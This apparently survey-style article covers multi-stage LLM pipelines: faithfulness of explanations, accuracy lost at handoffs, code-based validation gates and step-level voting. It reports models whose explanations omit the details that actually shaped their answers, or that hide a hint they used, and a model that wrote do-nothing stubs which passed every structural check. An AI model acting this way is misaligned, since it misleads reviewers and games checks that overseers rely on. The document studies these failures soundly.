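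Luo and colleagues tested whether splitting the question reduces such hidden influences in newer models. They wrote their own version of factored decomposition and ran it on 100 questions designed to bring out social bias. In one, two women sit on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say which of them knew her material. They changed one detail of a question at a time and measured both how much the answers changed and how often the explanations gave that detail as a reason. If the explanations were faithful, the two measures would rise and fall together.

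Splitting raised the correlation between them from 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. With ordinary prompting, 12 details strongly affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers but seldom appeared in its explanations, and splitting did not reduce that number.

Luo and colleagues point out that the model still sees the whole question when it chooses the subquestions, so a hidden influence can affect that choice. A fixed chain would avoid this problem because the programmer writes the questions in advance, but neither this study nor Radhakrishnan's tested one.

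Handoffs may also leave out influences that the model did write down. Reasoning models produce separate thinking text before their answer, and pipelines commonly pass on only the answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer may simply omit most of the thinking text. Either way, developers will have more evidence if they store the thinking text as well as the handoffs.

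Luo and colleagues' own method controls what information the last call receives. The first call gives an answer and an explanation. A second model then deletes from the question every detail that was not given as a reason in the explanation, and a fresh call answers the shortened question. In the nursing example, that call could no longer favour the woman, because the question would not reveal who she was. The method cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to six for Qwen3.5-27B but did not reduce it for Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model's explanations gave different details as reasons from one run to the next, so the second model's deletions varied too.

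## What a chain loses at its handoffs: a four-stage maths pipeline

A later call that can't see the original question has to rely on the handoff, which may leave out necessary information. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost this way by running two versions of maths pipelines on the same problems. In one version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output, while in the other it also saw the original problem. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax.

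### One problem through four stages

Their main pipeline has four stages, each a single call with a fixed prompt. As an invented illustration, take this problem: "A library has 600 books. It lends a quarter of them in the morning and a third of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left?" With handoffs only, a run might go like this:

1. **Extract.** The first call reads the problem and lists the quantities and the question: 600 books, 1/4 lent in the morning, 1/3 lent in the afternoon, find how many are left.
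2. **Set up.** The second call reads the list and writes an expression: 600 − 600 × 1/4 − 600 × 1/3.
3. **Compute.** The third call works out the expression and gets 250.
4. **Format.** The last call puts 250 into the required answer format.

The right answer is 300, because the library lends a third of the 450 books left after the morning. Every quantity in the list is correct, but the list omits the words "of the rest", so it doesn't show what the third is a third of. The set-up call therefore produces the wrong expression, which the last two calls process correctly.

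In the other version, the software adds the whole problem to each later prompt under the heading "Original problem (for reference)". The set-up call's prompt then includes the phrase "of the rest", so the call can write 600 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 300. The model, stages, instructions and output limit stay the same, including the now false statement in each later stage's instructions that it doesn't have the original problem.

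### How large the loss is

Bu and colleagues tested 21 models with public weights from nine organisations. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The problems came from GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In each comparison, both versions of the pipeline attempted the same 200 problems.

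Google's gemma-3-12B had the largest loss, on MATH-500. It solved 30 of the 200 problems with handoffs only and 111 with the original problem restored, a difference of 40.5 percentage points. It solved 159 in a single call with step-by-step reasoning. The table compares it with the three newest models in the study, all on MATH-500 with the four-stage pipeline.

| Model | Handoffs only | Problem restored | Single call | Tax (points) |
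|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% | 40.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 |

Most of the other models lost accuracy too. On the four-stage pipeline, 17 of the 20 models that ran MATH-500 and 16 of the 20 that ran GSM-Hard showed a tax too large to attribute to chance. Bu and colleagues pooled these tests with tests of two three-stage pipelines, for a total of 118. With that many tests, some would look positive by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. Seventy tests remained positive after this correction, and 54 after a stricter one that limits the chance of even one false alarm.

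The failures were concentrated in pipelines where a stage passed on only the quantities and the question. In those pipelines, 59 of 76 tests remained significant after the first correction, and the average tax was 15.2 points. Where the stage restated the problem more fully, 11 of 42 tests remained significant, and the average tax was 3.9 points.

Restoring the problem also makes the prompts longer, and the added length might itself improve accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks and kept its layout. This placebo text added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did. On GSM-Hard, the only benchmark where they ran this check, accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models they tried, so length alone did not help. They didn't let the handoff-only pipeline use the extra tokens for more reasoning or a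 second attempt, which might have recovered some of the loss.

For accuracy alone, a single call is usually the better choice on problems like these. Even with the problem restored, the four-stage pipeline beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Some single calls ran out of tokens before they finished, so their true advantage may be larger. Where the single call beat the handoff-only pipeline by more than five points, restoring the problem closed a median of 63% of the gap.

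### What sets the loss

A single instruction can make a large difference to the tax. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied what one stage had to pass on and in what format. The shorter instruction asked for the numerical quantities and the question, and the longer one added "every relationship stated between them". Each had two versions, one asking for a structured list and the other for prose. The table gives the tax in points for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500.

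| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Leaving out the relationships between quantities added 7 points to the tax when the handoff was written in prose and 29.5 points when it was a list. Prose may be safer because it is hard to restate a problem in sentences without mentioning how its quantities relate. In the library example, the longer instruction should produce an entry such as "1/3 of the books left after the morning", which is all the set-up call needs.

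When the stage wrote a list, all nine models tested on MATH-500 lost fewer points if the instruction asked for relationships, as did three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The fourth lost 2.0 points with either instruction.

However, the 36.5-point figure may be partly due to an instruction poorly suited to these problems. Many competition problems are about equations or shapes, and a list of "numerical quantities" captures little of them. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts, the tax fell by 11.5 to 35.0 points on all seven models that had one. But the same change to a four-stage pipeline raised gemma-3-12B's tax from 35.5 to 45.0 points, so a poorly suited instruction can't explain all the losses.

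Accuracy also depends on where the programmer divides the task. In a companion study, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 120 GSM-Hard problems. When later stages saw only the handoffs and not the original problem, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% on the four-stage pipeline and 85.0% on a three-stage one, whose stages were "understand", "solve" and "answer". A single call scored 83.3%. On all four models, the difference between the three-stage pipeline and a single call could have been due to chance. On these problems, the three-stage pipeline could therefore hide the original problem from its later stages without a detectable loss of accuracy.

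### Where to show the problem again

If only one handoff loses information, only one later stage needs the original problem. Bu and colleagues built a pipeline in which the first stage restated the problem in prose, a listing stage reduced that to a list of quantities, and a solving stage worked from the list. Giving the original problem to the solving stage alone raised gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.5 points, almost as much as giving it to every later stage (25.0 points). Giving it to the listing stage alone lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

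On both benchmarks, all seven models did better when the solving stage saw the problem than when the listing stage did. On MATH-500, all seven did slightly worse when the listing stage saw it than with no repair. Everything after the listing stage depends on it, but that stage already had a full restatement of the problem. Its instruction asked only for quantities, so it presumably left out the relationships again.

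In the companion study, the researchers put a wrong value in the first handoff and varied how many of the three later stages also received the original problem. With Qwen3-14B, the pipeline solved 25 of the 120 problems when none of those stages received it. The pipeline solved 43 more when the next stage received it, another 7 when two stages did, and no more when all three did.

### Predictions that failed

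Bu and colleagues recorded dated predictions before scoring them, and many were wrong. They expected supplying half of the problem's words to recover at least 30% of the loss, but it recovered almost nothing on any of the three models they tried. Supplying three quarters of the words recovered between 15% and 40%.

The researchers also proposed a rule for predicting which stage would lose accuracy: a stage that receives a bare list suffers if it may write only an expression, but not if it may reason for itself. They fixed their predictions before running two new pipelines. In one of them, both kinds of stage received the same kind of list. Contrary to the rule, the stage that could reason gained more from seeing the problem on all four models. For gemma-3-12B, that stage gained 46.0 points and the other gained 9.0. Of the four deciding predictions, three failed and the fourth could not be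 scored. The researchers now recommend measuring the effect of each stage separately.

Their explanation of the loss didn't fully hold for newer models either. In the older models on MATH-500, the handoff's content and form mattered more on average than whether the next stage could reason. For gemma-4-12B, changing the handoff made a difference of only 1.25 points, compared with 14.25 points for letting the next stage reason.

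The project originally aimed to test a classifier that reads a pipeline's prompts and picks the stages that should see the problem. Bu and colleagues withdrew the seven main predictions of that plan without formally scoring them, and they report that their data contradict five. They also chose which tests belonged in the group of 118 only after the experiments had ended, so the count of 70 is a summary of what they found rather than the result of a planned test. The main gemma-3-12B result doesn't depend on the grouping, because a gap of 81 problems out of 200 is far too large to be chance.

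### Larger models and other tasks

The tax will probably differ in size for other kinds of work. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the researchers wrote the pipelines by hand. On LastLetter, a simple task about the letters in words, the tax was smaller than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 7.5 points in one pipeline, compared with 27.0 on MATH-500.

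Many real pipelines also pass on more than one message. According to the companion study, no widely used framework restricts each stage to the previous output by default. When every stage could see all earlier outputs, but still not the problem, Qwen3-14B's accuracy without a planted error rose from 56.7% to 78.3%. The other three models' accuracy changed by five points or less. For some models, part of the accuracy loss therefore comes from hiding the earlier outputs rather than the problem.

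Much stronger models can lose information in handoffs too. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All the rules could fit in a note of that length, and models given such a note by the game's designer nearly always succeeded.

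All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, including the two strongest, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round. In the later rounds, Astra averaged 4.12 points out of 5 in the chain and 4.57 as a single agent.

For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Liu took the ten games where each model lost the most and let the writer of each note read the record of every earlier round. This recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra, without making the notes longer.

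More detailed instructions to the writer barely helped Sol, whereas a longer instruction had helped in Bu's maths pipelines. This is probably because a model listing the facts of a maths problem can already identify the relationships and only needs to be told to include them, while a player that has seen one round and a short note often can't yet work out the rule.

Handoffs can also lose information in document review. Zhao (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted contradictory facts in sets of documents and compared single agents with systems in which a lead agent had to delegate the reading to workers. With delegation, the system retrieved both contradictory claims in 68.7% of cases, up from 50.2%, but detected the contradiction in only 13.2%, down from 16.2%. When the workers had retrieved both claims, they reported both only 35.2% of the time.

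### Accuracy against inspectable handoffs

A reviewer who sees only the handoffs, like the later stages, can't tell what has been left out. Nothing in the library list shows that "of the rest" is missing. The companion study added an inspector, an extra model call that reviews the pipeline's work. When the first handoff contained a planted error, an inspector without the original problem corrected no answers on either Qwen model. In pipelines with no planted error, it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the inspector the original problem raised accuracy under the planted error by 36 to 61 points, depending on the model. A person who checks handoffs probably needs the original problem too.

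Showing the original problem to the later stages makes answers more accurate, but it also makes a reviewer less sure that the handoff text they inspected determined the answer. A later stage that sees the problem can work out the answer afresh. The point about inspection is an inference, because Bu and colleagues measured accuracy and not how far a reviewer could rely on the handoffs.

The planted errors show that later stages can override a handoff. When Bu and colleagues gave the problem back to all three later stages, accuracy rose by 23 to 39 points, even though the first handoff still contained the wrong value. This helps when the handoff is wrong, but a later stage may also override a handoff that a reviewer has corrected.

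How much the later stages still rely on the handoff varies by model. The researchers kept the problem visible and replaced the handoff that had carried the planted error with meaningless filler of the same length. Phi-4 scored 82.5%, exactly what it scored with a genuine handoff, so it didn't need the handoff. But it didn't ignore the handoff either, since the wrong value cut its score to 58.3%. Qwen3-14B fell from 86.7% with a genuine handoff to 40.8% with filler.

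*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Twelve models filled in a structure, such as a grading checklist, and then gave a decision that should follow from it by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the structure and asked for the decision again, with the original input still visible. In a fact-checking task, the average model's decision matched its own checklist in about 72% of cases before the edit, but its decisions matched the checklist both before and after the edit in only about 49%. Models tended to rely less on the structure when they could solve the task directly from the input.

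The gap largely disappeared when the models passed the structure to a tool that calculated the decision. In the library example, code would evaluate an expression that a reviewer has approved. Code can't replace a stage that needs judgement, but a programmer can still give more information to the writer of a handoff instead of its reader. Liu's best notes came from a writer that saw the full record, while the next agent saw only the note.

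If a later stage needs the original problem, the programmer can measure how closely the stage follows the handoff by changing a fact in the handoff and running the stage again. For example, if the library has 600 books in the problem and the programmer changes this to 900 in the list, a final answer of 450 rather than 300 would show that the stage followed the list.

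## Checks written in code: workflow generation and record extraction

Ordinary code can both calculate from a model's output and check it. Such a check takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same output, but the programmer has to define exactly what counts as wrong. This is easy for structural errors, such as a missing field or a word where a number belongs, which break the format that later software expects. It is much harder for semantic errors, where the format is correct but the meaning is wrong, such as a $60 refund to the wrong customer.

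### A workflow generator at IBM

IBM's Concert Workflows automates IT jobs, such as closing network ports left open. Users build a workflow from ready-made action blocks that each perform one operation on another system. They can also describe the job in plain language and have a language model write the workflow in JSON, a text format for structured data. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of this workflow generator.

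The old version was already a pipeline. It interpreted the request, searched for suitable blocks and wrote a plan, but then produced the entire workflow in one call. That call had to declare every variable, fill in every block, nest some blocks inside loops and conditions, and connect all the inputs and outputs. Most models struggled with this, and their workflows contained malformed JSON, incorrect references to blocks and values of the wrong type.

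The new version plans first, searches for blocks, revises the plan to fit what it found, and then builds the workflow in three stages:

1. The model lists the variables, with a name, type and default value for each.
2. It builds the top-level blocks and fills in their inputs.
3. It builds the blocks that belong inside loops and conditions.

The main check comes after the third stage, not between the stages. A program confirms that every block exists in IBM's catalogue, compares the workflow with the schema, and checks that the required variables are present and the inputs have the right types. It reports the line number of each fault. Code then repairs simple faults, such as badly escaped characters, and a model writes a patch for the rest. The program checks the patched workflow again, for at most two rounds by default. The old version had the same check and kind of patch, but its patches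 often failed on deeper faults, such as wrongly declared variables.

The researchers ran each of 29 requests, based on what real users had asked for, eight times per model and version. A workflow counted as valid if it passed the checks and displayed correctly in the product. The table shows the old version's result first, then the new one's.

| Model | Produced any workflow | Produced a valid workflow | Requests satisfied |
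|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 60.3% → 96.6% | 31.5% → 84.1% | 27.6% → 17.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.8% → 98.7% | 33.2% → 95.7% | 17.2% → 34.5% |
| Mistral Medium | 55.6% → 100% | 39.2% → 96.1% | 27.6% → 44.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.3% → 81.5% | 53.0% → 74.1% | 6.9% → 34.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.7% → 99.6% | 57.8% → 90.5% | 27.6% → 55.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.0% → 100% | 82.8% → 97.8% | 24.1% → 6.9% |

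All six models produced more valid workflows with the new version, though for different reasons. Mistral Small had seldom produced a workflow with the old version, but 77 of the 83 it did produce were valid. Nearly all of its gain was therefore in yield, the share of requests that get any answer. Llama 3.3 produced fewer workflows than before (189, down from 221), which Wrenn and colleagues could not fully explain, but more of them were valid (172, up from 123). Its average time doubled to 151 seconds, and its cost rose from 2.9 to 7.9 cents per workflow.

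For the last column, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether valid workflows did what the user had asked. It graded three workflows per request, and a request counted as satisfied if at least two passed. Granite's decline could be chance, since it fell only from eight satisfied requests to five, out of 29. The decline for gpt-oss-120b looks real, because its average quality score also fell, from 58.9 to 44.9 out of 100.

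The new version often led gpt-oss-120b to write a stub, a workflow containing a single comment saying that the necessary actions were unavailable. A stub has no misused blocks or badly typed inputs, so it passes every structural check. As a result, the model that produced the most valid workflows satisfied the fewest requests. The researchers left unusually small workflows out of the grading, so they may have undercounted the stubs.

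Nobody has yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of experts, although the team is building a set of correct workflows for that purpose. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the generation call, because the new version also had more documentation and examples to draw on, planned earlier, and made some repairs in code. Mistral Small's average input rose from about 24,000 to 95,000 tokens.

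### Checking a plan before anything runs

In IBM's system, the model writes the workflow, and code then checks it for faults. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) gives the model much less freedom. The model can only choose from 25 components, put them in order and supply their settings. Each component is a program that a person wrote in advance, with fixed input and output types such as file paths, tables of data and database connections.

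One task is to read a file of employees, keep those with a salary above 40,000, store them in a database, query it, and save the result. This plan would work:

| Component | Takes | Returns | Setting from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSVParser | File path | Table | Name of the input file |
| DataFilter | Table | Table | `salary > 40000` |
| SQLiteConnector | Table | Database connection | Names of the database and its table |
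| QueryEngine | Database connection | Table | The query |
| CSVExporter | Table | File path | Name of the output file |

Before anything runs, a program checks seven things:

- every component is on the list
- every link joins two components in the plan
- the output type matches the input type across each link
- the links don't form a loop
- no component is left unconnected
- every component after the first has exactly one input
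- every required setting is present

If the plan fails any check, the run stops, with no retry or repair. Otherwise, code assembles the ready-made programs in order and runs them without calling the model again.

If the model leaves out SQLiteConnector, DataFilter would pass a table to QueryEngine, which accepts only a database connection, so the type check would reject the plan. But if the model writes the wrong filter condition, such as `salary < 40000`, the plan passes all seven checks, because the last one confirms only that the filter has a condition. The program then runs without an error and saves a file listing the wrong employees.

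Harikumar tested PlanCompiler on 300 data-processing tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the planner. Each task ran three times and counted as a success only if all three runs passed. PlanCompiler succeeded on 278 tasks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote ordinary Python code with no component list, succeeded on 202 and 187. PlanCompiler's model calls cost $0.36 in total, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude. In one of the six groups of tasks, which involved moving data into a database and out again, Claude succeeded on 45 of 50 tasks and PlanCompiler on 42.

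In nine of PlanCompiler's 22 failures, the type check rejected the plan, mostly because the model had confused a database connection with the path of a database file. In the other 13, the plan passed and the program ran, but the output lacked the required "count" column. The component for counting rows always uses that name, but the model had counted them in a database query instead, which named the column "COUNT(*)". The validator didn't catch this because it doesn't examine the text of queries.

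The seven checks probably explain little of PlanCompiler's lead, because a rejected plan still counts as a failure. The ready-made components seem to matter more, since they prevent the model from importing a library that doesn't exist or renaming a variable halfway through. The test software also replaced faulty links with a simple chain before the checks ran, so several of the checks had few faults left to catch.

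The benchmark also favours PlanCompiler, because Harikumar designed the tasks around its components. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from giving the count column another name, such as "total" or "frequency". If those outputs were otherwise correct, accepting other names from both systems would raise GPT-4.1's score to roughly 246 and PlanCompiler's to roughly 291, reducing PlanCompiler's lead from 76 tasks to 45.

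A programmer can sometimes turn part of a semantic error into a structural one. In an early version of PlanCompiler, the sort direction was an optional setting with a default. When a task called for descending order and the model left the setting out, the program sorted the wrong way without any warning. Harikumar made the setting required, so the validator now rejects a plan that omits it, although the model can still supply the wrong direction.

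Code can check more of a workflow's meaning if somebody writes down what each step needs and what it provides. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write these annotations, then used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to test whether earlier steps supply everything later ones need. In one workflow for repairing software, the step that verified the repair needed evidence from an earlier step but ran in a fresh context without it. Lean can detect this kind of loss before a run, whereas Bu and colleagues measured it by running their maths pipelines.

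Wang and colleagues used five models to compare workflows that passed the check with workflows that failed it. On 50 hard programming problems, the workflows that passed solved 58.3% on average, compared with 43.5% for those that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each average covers only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could have changed it a lot. The proof assumes that every model call does what its annotation specifies, which is the part most likely to go wrong.

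### Extracting records: accuracy and yield

Record extraction, which turns free text into structured entries, also produces outputs that are well formed but wrong. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised industrial shift logs for the next crew. A single prompt produced valid JSON every time, but every summary had at least one required section missing or empty.

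The engineers checked which output fields had values that already existed in the log. More than half did, including timestamps and severity ratings, and code now copies those values. A model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need judgement, and code merges its answers by entry number. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the log's value and records the mismatch. A second model call then links the summary's conclusions to the log entries they are based on.

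On 15 invented logs, the share of summaries with every section filled rose from 0% to 47% with the new pipeline, then to 73% and 100% after repairs. All the failures had come from shifts for which the operator recorded no system conditions, which left some sections empty. The pipeline now fills such a section with a statement saying what it checked and that it found nothing, so the next crew knows the section wasn't left out by accident. However, the code may write the same reassuring statement if the model overlooks a follow-up task. The 100% figure measures only whether the sections are filled, and Microsoft gives no score for the model's judgements.

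Newer models make fewer structural errors, so format checks catch fewer errors than they used to. Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks*, a vendor's own benchmark that includes models from late 2026, gives a median score of 9.24 (best 10.0) for producing structured output and 6.93 (best 7.69) for extracting separate facts. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but a list with missing facts can still fit the schema.

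Other checks look for doubtful content. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) benchmarks six reliability layers, which are checks added around an extraction step. The records apparently concerned adverse drug events (harm to patients from medicines). Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records instead of correcting them, and did not recover accuracy. Replacing generation with lookups in code improved reliability more. The benchmark is one practitioner's course project, from a set that InfoQ collects in *Engineering on Shifting Ground*.

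Checks that withhold records affect the results differently from checks that correct them. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records and gets 800 right. If a vote withholds the 150 records on which repeated extractions disagree, and 110 of those are wrong, 850 records remain, of which 760 (89%) are right. If a program instead looks up each drug's code in an official list, so that the model doesn't have to write it, and this corrects 60 records, all 1,000 remain, of which 860 (86%) are right.

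| Method | Records released | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Vote, withhold disagreements | 850 | 760 | 89% |
| Look up the drug code | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

Voting has the highest accuracy but delivers the fewest correct records, a trade-off like that of stopping on rejection in the refund example. Neither voting nor lookup helps if the model missed a drug reaction, because there is no record to check. The InfoQ benchmark likewise found that the initial extraction limited the yield of the whole pipeline, and it recommends fixing extraction before adding more checks.

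### What a gate certifies, and what it does on failure

A gate certifies only the property that it tests. The table lists four such properties, with a wrong output that would pass each test.

| Property | How code tests it | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Compares the output with a schema | A stub that does nothing |
| Type | Compares each output type with the next input type | A filter that keeps the wrong employees |
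| Reference | Looks the item up in a catalogue or source record | A real order that belongs to another customer |
| Meaning | Compares the result with a known answer or an exact rule | Any error that the answer or rule doesn't cover |

When there is no known answer or exact rule to check against, a person or another model has to judge the meaning. IBM's team still recommends that a person review each workflow before it runs, since the best model satisfied only 55% of the requests.

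The programmer must also decide what happens when an output fails a check. PlanCompiler stops, which is safe but probably loses some tasks that a retry would have completed. The nine tasks with rejected plans had 27 runs in total, and the type check rejected the plan in only 12 of them. The model apparently produced an acceptable plan in many of the others. Retries would not have helped with the missing "count" column, because the validator accepted those plans.

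Repair works best when the code can look up the right value, as when Microsoft's pipeline restores a severity rating from the log. A patch written by a model is riskier. IBM's pipeline rechecks each patch, but faults that the checker can't detect may remain.

The remaining option is to pass the output to a person, which is practical only when there are few enough cases. *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events* (Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues) describes a system that searches Spanish health records for signs of suicidal behaviour. A small model classifies each text and refers the 9% it is least sure of to a larger model or a human reviewer. The database holds more than 2 billion records, and the researchers consider it unfeasible for clinicians to review 9% of them by hand. They suggest better automatic handling of uncertain cases, or a second layer of checks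 by language models.

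## Voting on every step: a million moves without an error

When a program has no known answer to check a model's output against, it can make the same call several times and compare the replies. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this at every step of a very long chain in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to solve a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves without making a wrong move.

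### One move per call

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 15 for four disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

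MAKER makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that works for any even number of disks:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The call returns the next move and the resulting position. With four disks, for example, the first call receives the position [[4, 3, 2, 1], [], []], in which each inner list gives the disks on one peg from bottom to top. It should return the move [1, 0, 1], meaning disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 1, and the position [[4, 3, 2], [1], []]. Code passes both to the next call, which receives no other history.

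A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would almost certainly fail long before the millionth. MAKER therefore puts each step to a vote. Code sends the same prompt repeatedly until one reply has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same only if both the move and the position match. No call includes another call's reply, so a wrong vote can't influence the next one.

Code also discards some replies before they can count as votes, which the researchers call red-flagging. It rejects any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, then calls the model again. The format check also requires a position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. In early experiments, replies with confused reasoning tended to be too long and badly formatted. In one, the model treated disk 2 as movable although it lay under disk 1. It listed three moves as legal where the strategy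 allows only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer k ahead and contains x wrong votes, it contains x + k right ones, so its probability is p^(x+k) × (1 − p)^x. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability p^x × (1 − p)^(x+k).

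The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever x is. The right answer therefore wins with odds of (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which gives:

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

All s steps must be right for the task to succeed:

P(task right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^s

With p at 99%, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

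| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Wrong steps expected | Chance that the whole task is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote is therefore enough for a task 99 times as long, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a task of s steps and an acceptable chance of failure ε, the lead k must be at least about ln(s/ε) / ln(p/(1 − p)). For a million steps and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to 3.7, so the lead has to be 4.

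The number of votes also stays manageable. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes, or 4.1 in this example. The total across all steps is proportional to s × ln s.

Using fewer, longer calls would cost far more once the calls got long enough. If each call makes m moves, two replies match only when all m moves match. Errors can occur in many different places, so most wrong replies match no other reply and those calls are wasted. By the researchers' formula, the cost rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move, so it grows exponentially with m. At 99% accuracy, the factor is 1.09 for 10 moves per call, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000.

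However, the growth starts slowly, and the formula treats a call's cost as proportional to its number of moves. In practice, every call also has to include the rules and the strategy. At one error per thousand moves, putting ten moves in each call would add about 1% to the cost in wasted votes but avoid nine out of ten copies of those instructions. Several moves per call may therefore have been cheaper than one, unless the model makes more errors when it has several moves to work out.

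### The full run

The researchers first tested several models on a random sample of steps for which they knew the right answers. Some small models made errors about as rarely as more advanced reasoning models, and adding disks hardly changed the error rates. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. It made roughly one error per thousand short replies. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of success with a lead of 2 and 99.9% with a lead of 3, so they chose 3.

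In the full run, voting produced the correct move at every step. Most steps were decided after three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round. The first three rounds therefore accounted for nearly all of the cost.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg. In some replies, the model read that peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end, so the wrong votes were split between two answers, which probably helped the right one. Meyerson and colleagues later drew more samples and confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing.

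Both wrong answers broke the puzzle's rules by putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A few lines of code could have rejected them without a vote. MAKER's format check didn't test whether moves were legal, and the researchers wanted to see how reliable the model itself could be. In a working system, a programmer would want both the rule check and the vote.

Discarding suspect replies helped mainly by reducing repeated errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. If errors were independent, about one step in the whole run would have had two wrong replies in its first two votes (1,048,575 × 0.001² ≈ 1). When the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, far more steps did. Discarding both kinds of reply eliminated some of these repeated errors.

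### When the same mistake wins the vote

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, so a high average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time at one step and always gives the same answer when it is wrong. Requiring a larger lead then makes the right answer less likely to win. It wins 23% of the time with a lead of 3 votes and only 2% with a lead of 10.

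Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of cells has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The researchers supplied the strategy, used each call for one move, and sampled answers until one led by 3 votes, as in MAKER. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 runs. The last column shows the results for their own method, LEAD.

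| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
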